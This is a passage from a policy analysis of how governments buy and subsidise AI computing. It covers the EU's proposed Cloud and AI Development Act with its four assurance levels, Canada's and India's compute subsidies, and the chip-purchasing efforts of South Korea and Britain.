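These arguments are weaker for phase 2. Expanding a large site at the full EU payment implies €800 million / 0.17 = €4.7 billion of equipment, and the money for it will not arrive before 2028. If European accelerators then cost 50% more for the same performance, filling a twentieth of the site with them would add 2.5% to the equipment bill, or about €118 million. Such an order could let a young chip company turn a prototype into a product, but the present scoring gives a consortium little reason to place it. X3 uses only phase 1 prices, so a higher cost in phase 2 would not hurt the bid directly, but the consortium would have to absorb it because the price formula follows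 the American chips.

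## The proposed European rules for buying cloud and AI services

The Gigafactories tender covers at most seven sites. Far more public money goes to the cloud and AI services that ministries, hospitals and town halls buy every year. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed common rules for these purchases in its *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). The act would sort cloud services into four "Union assurance levels", based mainly on how easily a foreign government or owner could interfere with them, and limit which levels each public body may buy. It would also make data centres quicker to build. The buying rules favour European cloud companies to some extent, but the building rules do not, and the hyperscalers could benefit most from them.

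### The problem as the Commission sees it

According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), the EU has too few data centres and depends on foreign companies for the services that run in them. Its data centre capacity was about 12.4 gigawatts in 2025, almost 3 gigawatts less than customers wanted. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have around 70% of the European cloud market, while the largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, have 2% each. European companies' combined share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there since.

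The Commission partly attributes this to public purchasing. In 2013 the CIA gave Amazon a $600 million cloud contract, and larger contracts from American defence and intelligence agencies followed. The Commission says this steady revenue helped the American companies build services that they brought to Europe just as demand was emerging there. It's hard to say how much the contracts mattered, since the same companies also had large private customers such as Netflix and enough cash to build ahead of demand. Still, this history is the best argument that European governments could help European firms in a similar way.

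### The four levels

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contain the criteria. At every level the provider must have an establishment in the EU and keep its equipment and the customer's data there, although a public body can waive the data rule below level 4. An American company's Irish subsidiary can do all of this. The levels differ mainly in these respects:

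| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-controlled providers | Allowed | Allowed, with safeguards | Only from countries the Commission approves | Not allowed |
| Staff | No general rule | Based in the EU | EU citizens | EU citizens |
| Foreign software | No specific limit | Allowed, with code audits and a plan for replacing it | As level 2 | Not if foreigners control its development |
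| Cybersecurity certificate | None, but must meet current standards | "Substantial" | "Substantial" | "High" |
| Proof | Self-assessment | Independent audit, reviewed yearly | As level 2 | As level 2 |

Even level 1 has one test concerning the provider's home government. A foreign-controlled provider must guarantee that its home country does not require it to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has such a rule, so Chinese-controlled providers would probably fail.

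At level 2, a foreign-controlled provider must show that its owners and their government cannot read customer data, degrade or cut off the service, or make the provider enforce foreign sanctions. From this level up, auditors check who really controls a provider, much as EuroHPC JU does for Gigafactory coordinators.

The criteria don't cover hardware, so a level 4 service could run entirely on Nvidia chips. The levels therefore do a lot to limit leakage through ownership but almost nothing to limit it through supply.

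### How a ministry would buy an AI service

Suppose a justice ministry wants an AI assistant that summarises court files and runs on a provider's servers. Only the hosting and delivery of the assistant count as a cloud service. The Commission's definition excludes the AI system and its underlying model, so the ministry could apparently use an American model on a European cloud, even at level 4.

Each member state must list the public activities that use cloud services and help preserve "public order", and must redo the list at least every two years. It considers activities in the sectors covered by the EU's main cybersecurity directive, such as energy, health and transport, and in fields such as defence, policing and justice. For each listed activity, the state chooses level 2, 3 or 4. It must consider how sensitive the data is and what would happen if a foreign government got hold of it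 or the service went down. The Commission sets the method and can overrule the choice of level.

Criminal court files would probably be on the list, and the state might well choose level 3 for them. If the ministry only wanted help drafting job adverts, the state would probably leave that off the list, and level 1 would be enough.

Next, the ministry looks in a public register of recognised services. To be listed at level 3, a provider pays for an audit and applies to the authority in its home member state. That authority has 60 days to check the evidence, and the other countries' authorities then have 60 days to object. A Microsoft subsidiary could not qualify unless the Commission had approved the United States.

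For innovative services, the ministry must also give marks for the bidder's contribution to a European cloud and AI industry, including its use of European hardware. The Commission suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120. This matters most at levels 1 and 2, where American companies can bid. Suppose price carries 40 points, the cheapest bid gets all of them and the others get proportionally less. If a European provider gets 11 of the 15 points and a hyperscaler's subsidiary gets 3, the European bid can cost up to 25% more and still tie:

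40 × (1 − 1/1.25) = 8 points

That is a stronger preference than in the Gigafactories tender, where the break-even premium was about 11%. But the law requires the criterion to be "ancillary and not decisive", and a bidder that lost because of the 8 points could argue that they were decisive. Foreign hardware can also earn marks where European hardware is not feasible.

The ministry may depart from the required level and buy an unrecognised service if the register has nothing suitable and no reasonable alternative exists, if a similar tender in the past year attracted no suitable bids, or if complying would mean "disproportionate cost". The Commission gives no figure for disproportionate cost. A ministry that wanted to keep its current supplier would have a strong incentive to call a 30% premium disproportionate, and a court might agree. If the ministry already has a contract below the required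 level, it has up to 12 months to move to that level.

These rules cover services that public bodies buy for their exclusive use, so they would probably not apply to Gigafactory time that governments buy for start-ups and researchers.

### Foreign law and data on European soil

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a warrant or order can make an American company hand over data it controls, wherever the servers are. The big cloud companies have responded with "sovereign" versions of their services, which use European subsidiaries, staff and data centres. In the proposal's preamble, the Commission concludes that such versions do not solve the problem, because the provider is still subject to foreign law, which could disrupt the service.

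Level 2 is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. If auditors take the requirement to prevent foreign access literally, probably no American-controlled provider can pass. If they accept contracts, separate management and technical barriers, the sovereign versions that the Commission criticised will pass. The second outcome seems more likely, because the Commission says that earlier enforcement of data-protection rules led to "compliance solutions rather than concrete changes".

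Technical barriers also protect some services better than others. If the ministry holds the encryption keys, the provider can store files without being able to read them. An AI assistant normally has to decrypt files to summarise them, so their protection depends much more on who runs the machines.

At level 3, the Commission can approve a foreign country only if it meets six conditions. Among other things, the country must open its public contracts to European cloud companies, have no means of forcing a provider to disrupt its service, and have no measures that impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology. The United States seems to fail on a plain reading, since the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off two models was a measure of this kind. Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which the Commission consulted while drafting, look like better candidates. But Washington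 could press the Commission for approval in trade talks.

### Who would fill the new data centres

The other half of the proposal deals with construction. Every country where companies are building data centres would have to designate at least one "acceleration zone" with a ready-made basic permit, and decide on any remaining permits within 12 months. The Commission could also name "strategic projects", which would get access to EU funds and which governments could subsidise within the state-aid rules. A project has to meet two of five criteria:

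- it supports essential public services
- it is highly sustainable or innovative
- it helps the electricity grid
- it uses European chips, servers or quantum computers
- it relieves a serious local shortage of computing capacity

None of these concerns who owns the site or who rents it. A hyperscaler's campus with efficient cooling and a large battery could qualify.

Hyperscalers also rent a lot of data-centre space from colocation operators. The European Commission forecasts that hyperscalers will account for 65% of demand for data centres in Europe by 2028, though European market figures usually include Britain. Operators like hyperscalers as tenants because they bring a quicker return on investment. One hyperscaler can take a whole building before it opens, while filling it with small customers might take years. Vacancy in the top European markets has fallen to 7.4%, and asking prices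 for small leases of 100 kilowatts have risen by 51% since 2022.

The Commission wants the EU to at least triple its capacity by 2030, which means adding about 24.8 gigawatts. If hyperscalers took 65% of that, they would gain 16.1 gigawatts, more than the EU's entire capacity in 2025. Most of this growth might happen without the Act. If faster permits and subsidies were responsible for a fifth of it, the Act would add about 5 gigawatts, and hyperscalers would use 3.2 of those.

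Keeping capacity scarce would not help European firms either. Small tenants lose out first when space is short, and the other 35% of the new capacity would come to 8.7 gigawatts. The plan's weakness is that it attaches no conditions to public support, such as reserving a share of each strategic project for smaller cloud companies. A government that imposed such a condition in the acceleration zones might even break the rule that access must be non-discriminatory. The ban on speculative reservations would not affect a hyperscaler that uses the capacity it rents. The data centre operators' trade association, EUDCA (2026), welcomed the plan two days after publication.

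### Objections from both sides

In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), Zuzanna Warso of Open Future and Kristina Irion argue that the Act would probably preserve the status quo. They estimate that the "public order" threshold leaves about 70% of public-sector activities at level 1, where hyperscalers can certify themselves. The proposal's text mostly supports them. The Commission expects that most public services will not need the highest levels, and hyperscalers could also qualify for level 2. But 70% of activities may not be 70% of spending, and a government could read "public order" broadly because many sectors are eligible.

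They also warn that the levels could become a ceiling. The Commission describes level 1 as a minimum, but under the article, bodies not on the list "shall use" level 1 services. A town that required level 3 for its school records might have to defend that choice against a bidder it had excluded.

CCIA, a trade association whose members include American cloud companies, calls the proposal discriminatory. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports the same complaint from several stakeholders, most of them non-European. Levels 3 and 4 do treat companies differently according to who controls them. The Commission defends the proposal on the grounds that the WTO's procurement agreement allows measures necessary to protect public order.

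This makes Warso and Irion's main recommendation, to drop the public-order threshold or define it broadly, riskier than it looks. The threshold limits the law's effect, but it also supports the EU's legal defence, because broader exclusions are harder to justify as necessary. The Commission has already weakened its case by listing a higher market share for European providers among the Act's objectives.

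European telecoms companies want governments to reserve more demand for them. The proposal has no quota for European suppliers in general, only a goal of awarding 25% of cloud and AI purchases to innovative small and medium-sized firms, which would not help a national phone company. Reserving more for the telecoms companies might not keep much more of the money in Europe. The European Commission notes that telecoms companies that moved into cloud services mostly partnered with American companies and became, in effect, resellers. At level 3, a European company could still run American software under a paid licence, which only level 4 would rule out.

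### Where the law stands

Parliament and the Council have equal say over the Act and still have to agree on a text. Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026) reported on 11 November that members of Parliament want the Act to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help European tech companies grow. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) predicts that the assurance levels will be one of the main points of dispute.

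Warso and Irion want to tighten the law by extending the criteria to critical hardware, making buying from several vendors the default, and requiring a public consultation before the Commission approves a foreign country for level 3. An ownership or tenant condition for strategic projects would limit the hyperscalers' gains more than any of these changes. Lawmakers could also loosen the law by softening the control test at level 3, making country approvals easier or widening the cost exception. After the final vote, the Commission could still amend the criteria itself unless Parliament or the Council objected.

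The proposed law would take years to produce results. If it entered into force at the end of 2027, governments would have until the end of 2028 to finish their first risk assessments, and some public bodies could take until the end of 2029 to switch providers.

The Commission plans to track European providers' share of cloud revenue and of data-centre ownership, the number of services audited at levels 2 to 4, and public spending on sovereign services. Its only target for the revenue share is an increase by 2035. The audit count would be a poor measure of success because it would rise if hyperscalers' subsidiaries passed at level 2. The ownership share would count a data centre as European even if its only tenant were Amazon.

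A more convincing result would be a larger rise in European providers' share among public bodies at levels 3 and 4 than among similar bodies at level 1 in the same country. That comparison would help separate the effect of the rules from a general move away from American suppliers. It would also need to count licence fees and chip purchases. Otherwise, moving a contract from Microsoft to a European reseller of Microsoft software would look like a complete success.

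## Subsidised computing time in Canada and India

The European proposal covers services that public bodies buy for themselves. Canada and India also subsidise computing that private companies choose and use. Canada refunds part of a company's cloud bill, while India collects price offers from cloud companies and pays part of the hourly price. At first both governments cared mainly that the servers were in their own country. In November 2026 Canada began paying much more if the cloud company was also Canadian-owned.

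### Canada's C$2 billion strategy

Canada's 2024 budget set aside C$2 billion for a Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy. A Government of Canada (2025) news release gives the main budget lines:

| Budget line | Maximum | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Compute Challenge | C$700 million | New or larger data centres in Canada |
| AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program | C$705 million | A Canadian-owned supercomputer, mainly for research |
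| Additions to existing public computing | C$200 million | Short-term needs |
| AI Compute Access Fund | C$300 million | Part of smaller companies' cloud bills |

Only the supercomputer had to be Canadian-owned, and it will be fairly small. C$705 million is roughly US$500 million, which would build a site of about 13 megawatts at Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada, which coordinates academic computing, has received C$85 million for 2025–27, according to Glenn Lockwood's notes, *Canadian sovereign AI*.

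### Cohere and the CoreWeave data centre

The first award from the Compute Challenge went to Cohere, a Toronto company that develops language models for businesses. Ottawa agreed to pay up to C$240 million of a C$725 million project, or about a third. Hemmadi (2025), in *Ottawa is putting $240M into Cohere’s $725M Canadian AI compute plan*, reported that Cohere would use the money to help buy computing from a new data centre run by CoreWeave, a cloud company based in New Jersey.

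The *Strategic Response Fund* statement from ISED, Canada's industry department, says that CoreWeave builds and operates the site in Cambridge, Ontario, and that Cohere is its "anchor tenant", the large customer whose contract justifies building it. The servers, which run on Nvidia chips, presumably belong to CoreWeave, whose business is renting out its own machines. The *CoreWeave* entry in the trade directory Baxtel says that CoreWeave leases the site from Related Digital, an American company, and that property records point to TowerBrook, a private equity firm with offices in New York and London.

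The project also covers more than computing. Its title in the federal disclosure record, ISED's *Grants and Contributions*, includes an "annotator workforce", meaning people who label training data. The agreement runs until April 2049, and Cohere may have to repay part of the money under conditions that aren't in the record. If servers last five years, CoreWeave or its successor will have replaced them several times by then, most likely with more foreign chips.

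Cohere, its staff and its intellectual property stay in Canada, as do the construction work, the operating jobs and the spending on electricity. The data is in Canada too, but an article in Policy Options, a Canadian policy magazine, points out that data centres run by American companies remain subject to the CLOUD Act. ISED's claim that the project would reduce "reliance on foreign infrastructure" is therefore true only of where the infrastructure is located.

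One of Cohere's founders told Hemmadi that the company could not get enough computing in Canada. Without the subsidy, Cohere would probably have kept training its models in the United States, where it had rented computing from Google and others. Nvidia would then have sold a similar number of chips for an American site. The subsidy seems to have added little to Nvidia's revenue, and its main effect was to move a data centre to Ontario and give CoreWeave a foothold there.

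Canadian data-centre operators objected that Ottawa was financing an American rival. A senior official told Hemmadi that Cohere had chosen the operator, and Cohere says it picked CoreWeave through a competitive process. The official also argued that Cohere was the only Canadian AI company large enough to justify a new site on its own, so the deal was a way to attract foreign investment and probably a one-off. Future awards would go mostly to Canadian companies that supply computing. I find this defence reasonable, but a government paying a third of the cost could have asked for something in return, such as capacity reserved for smaller Canadian companies. Other companies may rent at the site, but the published terms reserve nothing for them.

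### Refunding smaller companies' cloud bills

The Access Fund is open to Canadian companies with fewer than 500 employees that have revenue or have raised a substantial investment round. They can claim for computing that costs between C$100,000 and C$5 million, whether they use it to train models or run them for customers.

Under the first-phase rules in ISED's *Program Guide* (2025), the fund paid two-thirds of the bill for Canadian cloud services and half for non-Canadian ones, with support for the latter due to end on 31 March 2027. A service counted as Canadian if its provider had a Canadian registered entity and kept the servers and data in Canada, so services from Amazon's Montreal data centres would apparently have qualified for the higher rate.

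The new rules separate location from ownership. McIntyre (2026), in *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI*, reports that the fund now pays up to 80% if the provider is Canadian-owned and operated, makes its decisions in Canada, and stores and processes the data there. For a foreign company's Canadian subsidiary the maximum is 50%. A company with a C$1 million bill would pay:

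| Provider, with servers in Canada | First phase | Since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian-owned | C$330,000 | C$200,000 |
| Foreign-owned | C$330,000 | C$500,000 |

Canada's subsidy very strongly favours domestic providers. A customer pays 20% of a Canadian provider's price or 50% of a foreign one's, so the Canadian provider can charge up to 2.5 times as much (0.5 / 0.2) before the foreign one becomes cheaper for the customer. That is a break-even premium of 150%, compared with about 11% in the Gigafactories tender.

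If a Canadian provider charges C$1.5 million for computing that a hyperscaler sells for C$1 million, the customer saves C$200,000 by choosing the Canadian provider, and the government pays C$1.2 million instead of C$500,000. Competition among Canadian providers and their unsubsidised customers should keep most premiums well below 50%, but only if there are enough providers. Lockwood's notes list Denvr, a Canadian company with a cluster of 128 servers, and Hypertec, which has talked of reserving up to 50,000 chips for Canadian use. The phone company Telus, whose AI data centre in Quebec runs on Nvidia chips, is also likely to benefit.

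The fund also supports less computing at the higher rate. C$700 million can subsidise C$1.4 billion of bills at 50%, but only C$875 million at 80%.

The amount of extra money that stays in Canada depends on what the providers spend it on. Assume, for illustration, that C$65 of every C$100 in cloud bills pays for imported equipment, C$25 pays for local costs and C$10 is profit. C$75 then leaves the country if the provider is foreign, and C$65 if it is Canadian. On a C$1 million bill, the government pays C$300,000 more when the provider is Canadian, and C$100,000 more stays in the country. Canada doesn't lose the C$300,000, because the customer keeps it, but this is an expensive way to move C$100,000 of profit. The better argument for the rule is that Canadian providers might grow large enough to compete without it.

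Demand for the fund is high, but the government has been slow to commit the money. BetaKit's *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs* (2026) reports commitments of just over C$118 million to 89 companies, averaging C$1.3 million each. That is about 40% of the original C$300 million, sixteen months after the first call for proposals closed. ISED had aimed to decide on proposals within 60 to 90 business days. Ottawa has nevertheless added C$700 million, and the first new call is for health and life sciences.

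### India's panel of cloud companies

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of about Rs 10,372 crore (a crore is ten million) over five years. Computing gets Rs 4,563 crore of that (roughly half a billion US dollars).

The Indian government invites companies with data centres in the country to offer accelerators by the hour, rather than buying the chips itself. The lowest offer for each type of accelerator sets the price that other companies must match to join the panel of suppliers. Start-ups, researchers and public bodies then apply for time, and the government pays up to 40% of the price.

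In January 2025 the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced a first panel of ten companies with 18,693 accelerators. Nvidia's H100 and H200 made up about 14,400 of them, or 77%, and the rest included AMD chips. Yotta, an Indian data-centre company, offered almost half of the total. By late 2025 the panel had grown to about 38,000 accelerators, including around 1,000 of Google's TPUs.

The first panel's prices were about Rs 116 an hour for lower-end computing and Rs 150 for high-end. With the full 40% subsidy, users pay about Rs 70 and Rs 90. The government later reported an average of around Rs 65 (about 75 US cents) after subsidy, but the chips differ so much that this average is a poor guide to the price of any one of them.

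The price before the subsidy, Rs 116, was about $1.30, when an H100 typically rented for $2 or more elsewhere. Competition for a place on the panel therefore probably saved users at least as much as the subsidy did. But low prices also leave providers with thinner margins, and so with less to spend on the next generation of chips.

The same low margins limit how much profit a foreign owner could take out, but they don't limit spending on imported equipment. If two-thirds of a Rs 116 price pays for imports, about Rs 77 goes abroad for every Rs 46 of subsidy, or Rs 1.7 per rupee. If half of the use would have happened without the subsidy, the subsidy causes about half of that outflow.

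India's general procurement rules favour suppliers with at least 50% local content. It is unclear how strictly the ministry applied these rules to the panel, but they could not have led to the use of Indian accelerators, because no Indian company had a competitive one to sell. The government did set domestic equipment requirements in solar power, where Indian factories existed.

Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, who work for the consultancy Accenture, offer a reason not to judge the scheme by its chip count. In their model, a country's control over its own AI models depends partly on the product of its data capacity D and its computing capacity C, each between 0 and 1:

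M = 1 − e^(−a·x) + θ × D × C (up to a maximum of 1)

Here x is direct spending on models, a is how productive that spending is, and θ is how much data and computing reinforce each other. For illustration, suppose D is 0.3 and C is 0.6. Raising C to 0.9 adds 0.09θ, while doubling D to 0.6 adds 0.18θ. Singh and Sengupta conclude that India has footholds in data and computing but weaker control over models. The model counts computing capacity the same way whoever made the chips, so it cannot measure leakage.

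### Who gained

| Channel | Cohere's data centre | Canada's Access Fund | India's panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | Nvidia | Mostly American chip companies, whoever owns the cloud | Mainly Nvidia, then AMD and Google |
| Ownership | CoreWeave and the building's foreign owners | Foreign and Canadian clouds at first, with a strong tilt to Canadian ones now | Mostly Indian data-centre companies |
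| Use | Cohere, plus any company that rents the rest | Small Canadian companies | Indian start-ups, researchers and public bodies |
| Learning | CoreWeave | Cloud operators, increasingly Canadian | Indian cloud operators, but no Indian chip maker |

One Canadian investor shares in CoreWeave's gains. The Logic reported that its backers include an Ontario pension manager, alongside Nvidia.

The subsidies benefited users in both countries. Cohere got a large computing site near its headquarters. Sarvam, an Indian start-up building a national language model, reportedly received time on 4,096 H100s, far more than a start-up of its size could normally afford.

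### The turn towards domestic capacity in 2026

Canada has moved furthest. Stan (2026), in *Canada adds C$700M to its AI compute fund, favouring home-grown clouds*, reports that Ottawa has pledged to bring 500 megawatts of its own AI computing online. NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre of Canada's technology* (2026) describes the plan as financial backing for domestic capacity, which could mean privately owned sites. Private owners will probably have to provide most of the money, because at the same cost per gigawatt, 500 megawatts would cost about US$19 billion, more than ten times the whole 2024 strategy. Nichols (2026), in *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge*, links the pledge to smaller start-ups being crowded out of the market for computing. The pledge will help them only if its terms reserve capacity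 for them.

The Logic reported that Ottawa would also invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere as the company's valuation reached C$35.7 billion. If the full amount bought shares at that valuation, the state would own about 4.5%, and taxpayers would share in any profit, which the 2025 award did not clearly offer them. Tenstorrent, a chip designer founded in Toronto, is lobbying for data-centre funding and sovereign AI contracts. An order for its chips would be the first part of the Canadian programme to address the supply and learning channels.

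India is expanding its own computing programme while also trying to attract foreign cloud companies. The government has been planning a secure cluster of about 3,000 advanced accelerators for sensitive uses, which it would control itself. In February 2026 Vaishnaw said the shared pool would grow by another 20,000 chips. That month's budget offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services they sell to the world from Indian data centres. The tax holiday will probably bring in much more capacity than the panel has, and foreign companies will own the business it serves.

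Neither government appears to have published an audit or evaluation of these schemes. Canada has had little time to do so, since the first Access Fund awards date from May 2026. An evaluation would also need data that the public records lack. The disclosure record for Cohere's C$240 million names Cohere as the recipient and refers to CoreWeave only as "a Data Centre provider". If ISED records the Access Fund awards in the same way, outsiders can see which 89 companies received the C$118 million but not which cloud providers they paid.

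## Orders reserved for home-designed chips in South Korea and Britain

Canada and India left the choice of chips to the cloud companies, which mostly bought from Nvidia. South Korea and Britain have start-ups that design accelerators, and both governments have tried to guarantee them customers. South Korea wanted domestic chips to fill as much as half of a national data centre by 2030, but dropped the target after two tenders drew no bids. Britain set aside part of a new supercomputer's chip budget for home-designed chips, and in December 2026 awarded contracts worth £146.8 million to three British start-ups.

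The Korean start-ups make neural processing units (NPUs), which handle only the arithmetic that neural networks need, while GPUs can do many other kinds of calculation. Most Korean NPUs for data centres are meant for inference, which means running a finished model, not training a new one.

### Two tenders without a bid

In January 2025 South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT invited companies to help build the National AI Computing Center, a data centre outside the Seoul area with a budget of up to 2.5 trillion won (about US$1.9 billion). A joint company would own it, with the public sector holding 51% of the shares. Several ministries set the target for domestic chips at "up to 50%" by 2030 in a joint plan, *‘국가 AI역량 강화방안’ 후속조치* (2025).

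Private investors had to contribute about 200 billion won by 2030, according to Asia Business Daily's *First Public Call for AI Computing Center Draws Zero Applications*. They also had to buy out the public shares, with interest, if the joint company closed.

Financial News (2026) reports that more than 100 companies took part in a government briefing, but none had bid when the call closed in May. The ministry reopened it on the same terms on 2 June and again received no bids by 13 June. The second failure adds little evidence, because companies had only eleven days to bid and a presidential election fell on the second day. Some companies preferred to wait for the new government's AI policy.

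The ministry rewrote the terms for a third call in September 2025, which Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Reopened for Bids with Government Stake Below 30%* describes:

| | First and second calls | Third call |
|---|---|---|
| Public share of the joint company | 51% | Under 30% |
| Duty to buy out the public shares | Yes | No |
| Domestic chips | Up to 50% by 2030 | Bidders propose their own plans |
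| Tax credit on the investment | 1–10% | 15–25% |
| Bids | 0 | 1 |

Two state-owned banks would also take preferred shares and lend to the project. The only bid came from a consortium led by Samsung SDS, Samsung's IT services company, that includes Naver Cloud, Kakao and the phone company KT. In May 2026 the ministry confirmed the consortium as the operator, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung SDS Consortium Finalized as Operator for National AI Computing Center Project*. Public investors are putting in 116 billion won, or 29%, of the 400 billion won in share capital. Construction began in August at Haenam, in the south-west, and full service should start in 2028.

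### How much the chip rule mattered

The ministry dropped the chip target and the ownership terms together, so it is unclear from the third call which had kept bidders away. The companies complained mostly about ownership and liability. In Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Sees Zero Bids Twice in a Row*, an industry insider objected that companies had to give joint guarantees or accept liability in a public-led project with poor profit prospects.

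The buy-out duty could have added heavily to the private investors' losses. If the centre had failed after five years with nothing left to sell, the first terms would have cost them their own 200 billion won and required them to repay the public side's investment, which was capped at 200 billion won, plus interest. At 5% a year, that repayment comes to 255 billion won, for a total loss of 455 billion. Under the final terms they would lose only the 284 billion won they put in. They accepted the larger investment once they had control and a limit on their losses.

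The chip target could have been costly too. If accelerators and networking take 60% of the 2.5 trillion won, a 50% domestic share would mean 750 billion won of domestic equipment, almost twice the joint company's share capital. A centre with that much equipment and few customers for it would be in serious trouble. Bizhankook reported that the government was thinking about removing the chip condition as well as easing the buy-out clause, so officials probably thought the condition was deterring bidders. But "up to 50%" allowed a much smaller share, and the deadline was five years away. The ownership terms were probably enough to stop the bids on their own, and the chip target was a further worry. Even after the government removed both, only one consortium came forward, which suggests that companies still doubted the demand.

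A quota for Korean chips would also have run into the same WTO rulings as a local-content rule in the Gigafactories tender.

Foreign suppliers will probably provide most of the centre's chips. The consortium based its bid on Nvidia's B200, but the ministry said at the groundbreaking that it had fixed neither the model nor the planned number of 15,000, according to Money Today's *B200 and 15,000 GPUs also flexible* (2026). Korean chips get a zone for testing prototypes and, later, another where proven NPUs can run commercial services. Foreign companies won't own the centre, since the consortium's members are Korean, but they can still earn money by supplying it. Some of that money returns to Korea because Samsung and SK Hynix make the memory that Nvidia's accelerators need.

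### What Korea has bought

The state's direct purchases are even more lopsided. *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급* (Choi, 2026) reported the 2026 GPU purchase, and *정부, GPU 확보전 내년 '베라 루빈' 1만장 올인* (Choi, 2026) reported the plan for 2027. *공무원 AI도 국산 NPU로* (Han Jung-ho, 2026) described an order for domestic servers.

| Order | Budget (billion won) | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs, 2025 | 1,460 | About 13,000 Nvidia GPUs |
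| GPUs, 2026 | About 2,000 | 10,000 GPUs, including Nvidia's Vera Rubin |
| GPUs, planned for 2027 | About 4,000 | 10,000 Vera Rubin GPUs |
| NPU servers, 2026 | 10 | 18 servers from FuriosaAI and 7 from Rebellions |

In 2025 and 2026, the state budgeted about 340 won for GPUs for every won in the NPU order. The number of chips understates how fast GPU spending is growing, because each generation is more powerful and more expensive. The GPUs bought in 2026 are equivalent to about 19,000 B200s, according to Edaily's *B200 1.9만장·베라 루빈 국내 도입* (2026).

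The government also planned to spend 252.8 billion won in 2025 on helping domestic chip makers bring their products to market, including through testing and trial projects. But its GPU programme partly works against them. The state rents its Nvidia chips to companies for 5–10% of the market price and lets universities use them for free, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT to Support 4,000 Government-Secured GPUs*. Several Korean cloud companies rent out NPUs. If one of them charged half the market price of a GPU, a start-up that qualified for the state's GPUs would still pay five to ten times as much for the NPU. In their 2025 plan, the ministries considered requiring cloud companies that bought GPUs with public money to buy some NPUs too, which would have offset a little of this disadvantage.

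The NPU servers will run a chat assistant and at least five AI agents for civil servants. The servers account for 10 billion won of the project's 13.3 billion won cost. The rest pays for other work, including adapting AI models to two kinds of chip and connecting them to the government's network. The agency in charge will compare the NPUs with GPUs on performance, stability and cost, which should give later buyers better evidence than the makers' own figures.

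The chip makers want much larger orders. Kwon (2026), in *엔비디아 독주 뚫으려면 국내서 먼저 써야*, reported on a September meeting at the National Assembly where the head of Rebellions asked for public tenders to compare the actual performance of accelerators instead of tying specifications to a foreign GPU. FuriosaAI's chief executive called for large-scale deployment at home. In July, Park (2026), in *국내 대규모 AIDC 구축에 국산 NPU 활용 늘려야*, reported a proposal to set a target share of domestic chips in the country's next large data centres. The ministry had dropped that idea less than a year earlier.

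*국산 NPU 7개사 만난 국가AI전략위* (Lee, 2026) reports that seven NPU makers told the national AI committee in November that they still struggled to win first customers. Officials are planning a computing centre that uses only NPUs. As a hedge, the ministry agreed with AMD in July to explore systems that combine AMD's chips with Korean NPUs, which would reduce dependence on Nvidia but still rely on an American supplier.

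### Britain's promise to be the first customer

Britain chose what it calls an advance market commitment. *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector* describes the original version, a £100 million promise to buy inference chips that met set performance standards, modelled on the government's purchases of COVID vaccines. In June 2026 the sum rose to £150 million as part of a £750 million supercomputer project, according to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*. That project includes £400 million for chips, so suppliers outside the commitment can compete for the other £250 million.

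The main risk in such a scheme is setting the performance standard at the wrong level. If it is too low, researchers get chips they don't want to use. If it is too high, no company qualifies, and the promise costs nothing but helps nobody. The standard also goes out of date quickly, because a chip designed to match Nvidia's current best may be two generations behind by the time it is delivered.

Keir Starmer's government made the promise, and its successor awarded the first contracts on 6 December 2026. They went to Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, which is developing servers that compute with light, according to the UK government's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026). The contracts total £146.8 million, nearly all of the commitment. The systems will go into the AI Research Resource, the network of public supercomputers that researchers and the government's AI Security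 Institute use. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips in servers from the American company HPE and cost about £225 million. Dawn, in Cambridge, was built with Intel accelerators and Dell servers. Britain is spending about two-thirds of what Isambard-AI cost on three products with no comparable record in use.

The new contracts are far larger than Korea's NPU order. At about US$190 million, they are worth roughly 25 times as much.

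The UK government seems to have published no ownership test like the one in the EU's Gigafactories tender. It calls the winners British companies, and its *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) aims to capture more value through "UK-designed technologies". This suggests that where a chip is designed matters more than who owns the designer. A foreign-owned designer such as Graphcore, the Bristol company that Japan's SoftBank bought in 2024, could argue that it qualifies.

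A firm that wins an order could later move abroad or change owners. Stan (2026) reported in *UK plans to buy AI chips from British firms* that the purchases are meant to stop chip firms from leaving for the United States. Ministers can block a foreign takeover of an AI chip company on national security grounds. A state venture fund holds shares in OLIX and Fractile, so taxpayers would at least receive part of the price if either were sold. But those shares make the state both customer and part-owner, which gives it an awkward financial interest when it judges whether the chips are good enough.

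### What a small order does to costs

Much of a chip's cost comes before the first sale, when the company has to design it, write its software and pay a foundry for the masks that print the circuits. For illustration, suppose these upfront costs total $200 million, slightly less than the $220 million that OLIX raised in one funding round (UK government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*), and that making each chip costs $10,000.

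| | 5,000 chips | 500,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Design cost per chip | $40,000 | $400 |
| Cost of making each chip | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Total per chip | $50,000 | $10,400 |

If a rival chip with the same performance sells for $30,000, the maker loses $100 million on 5,000 chips and earns $9.8 billion on 500,000. It breaks even at 10,000 chips:

$200 million / ($30,000 − $10,000) = 10,000

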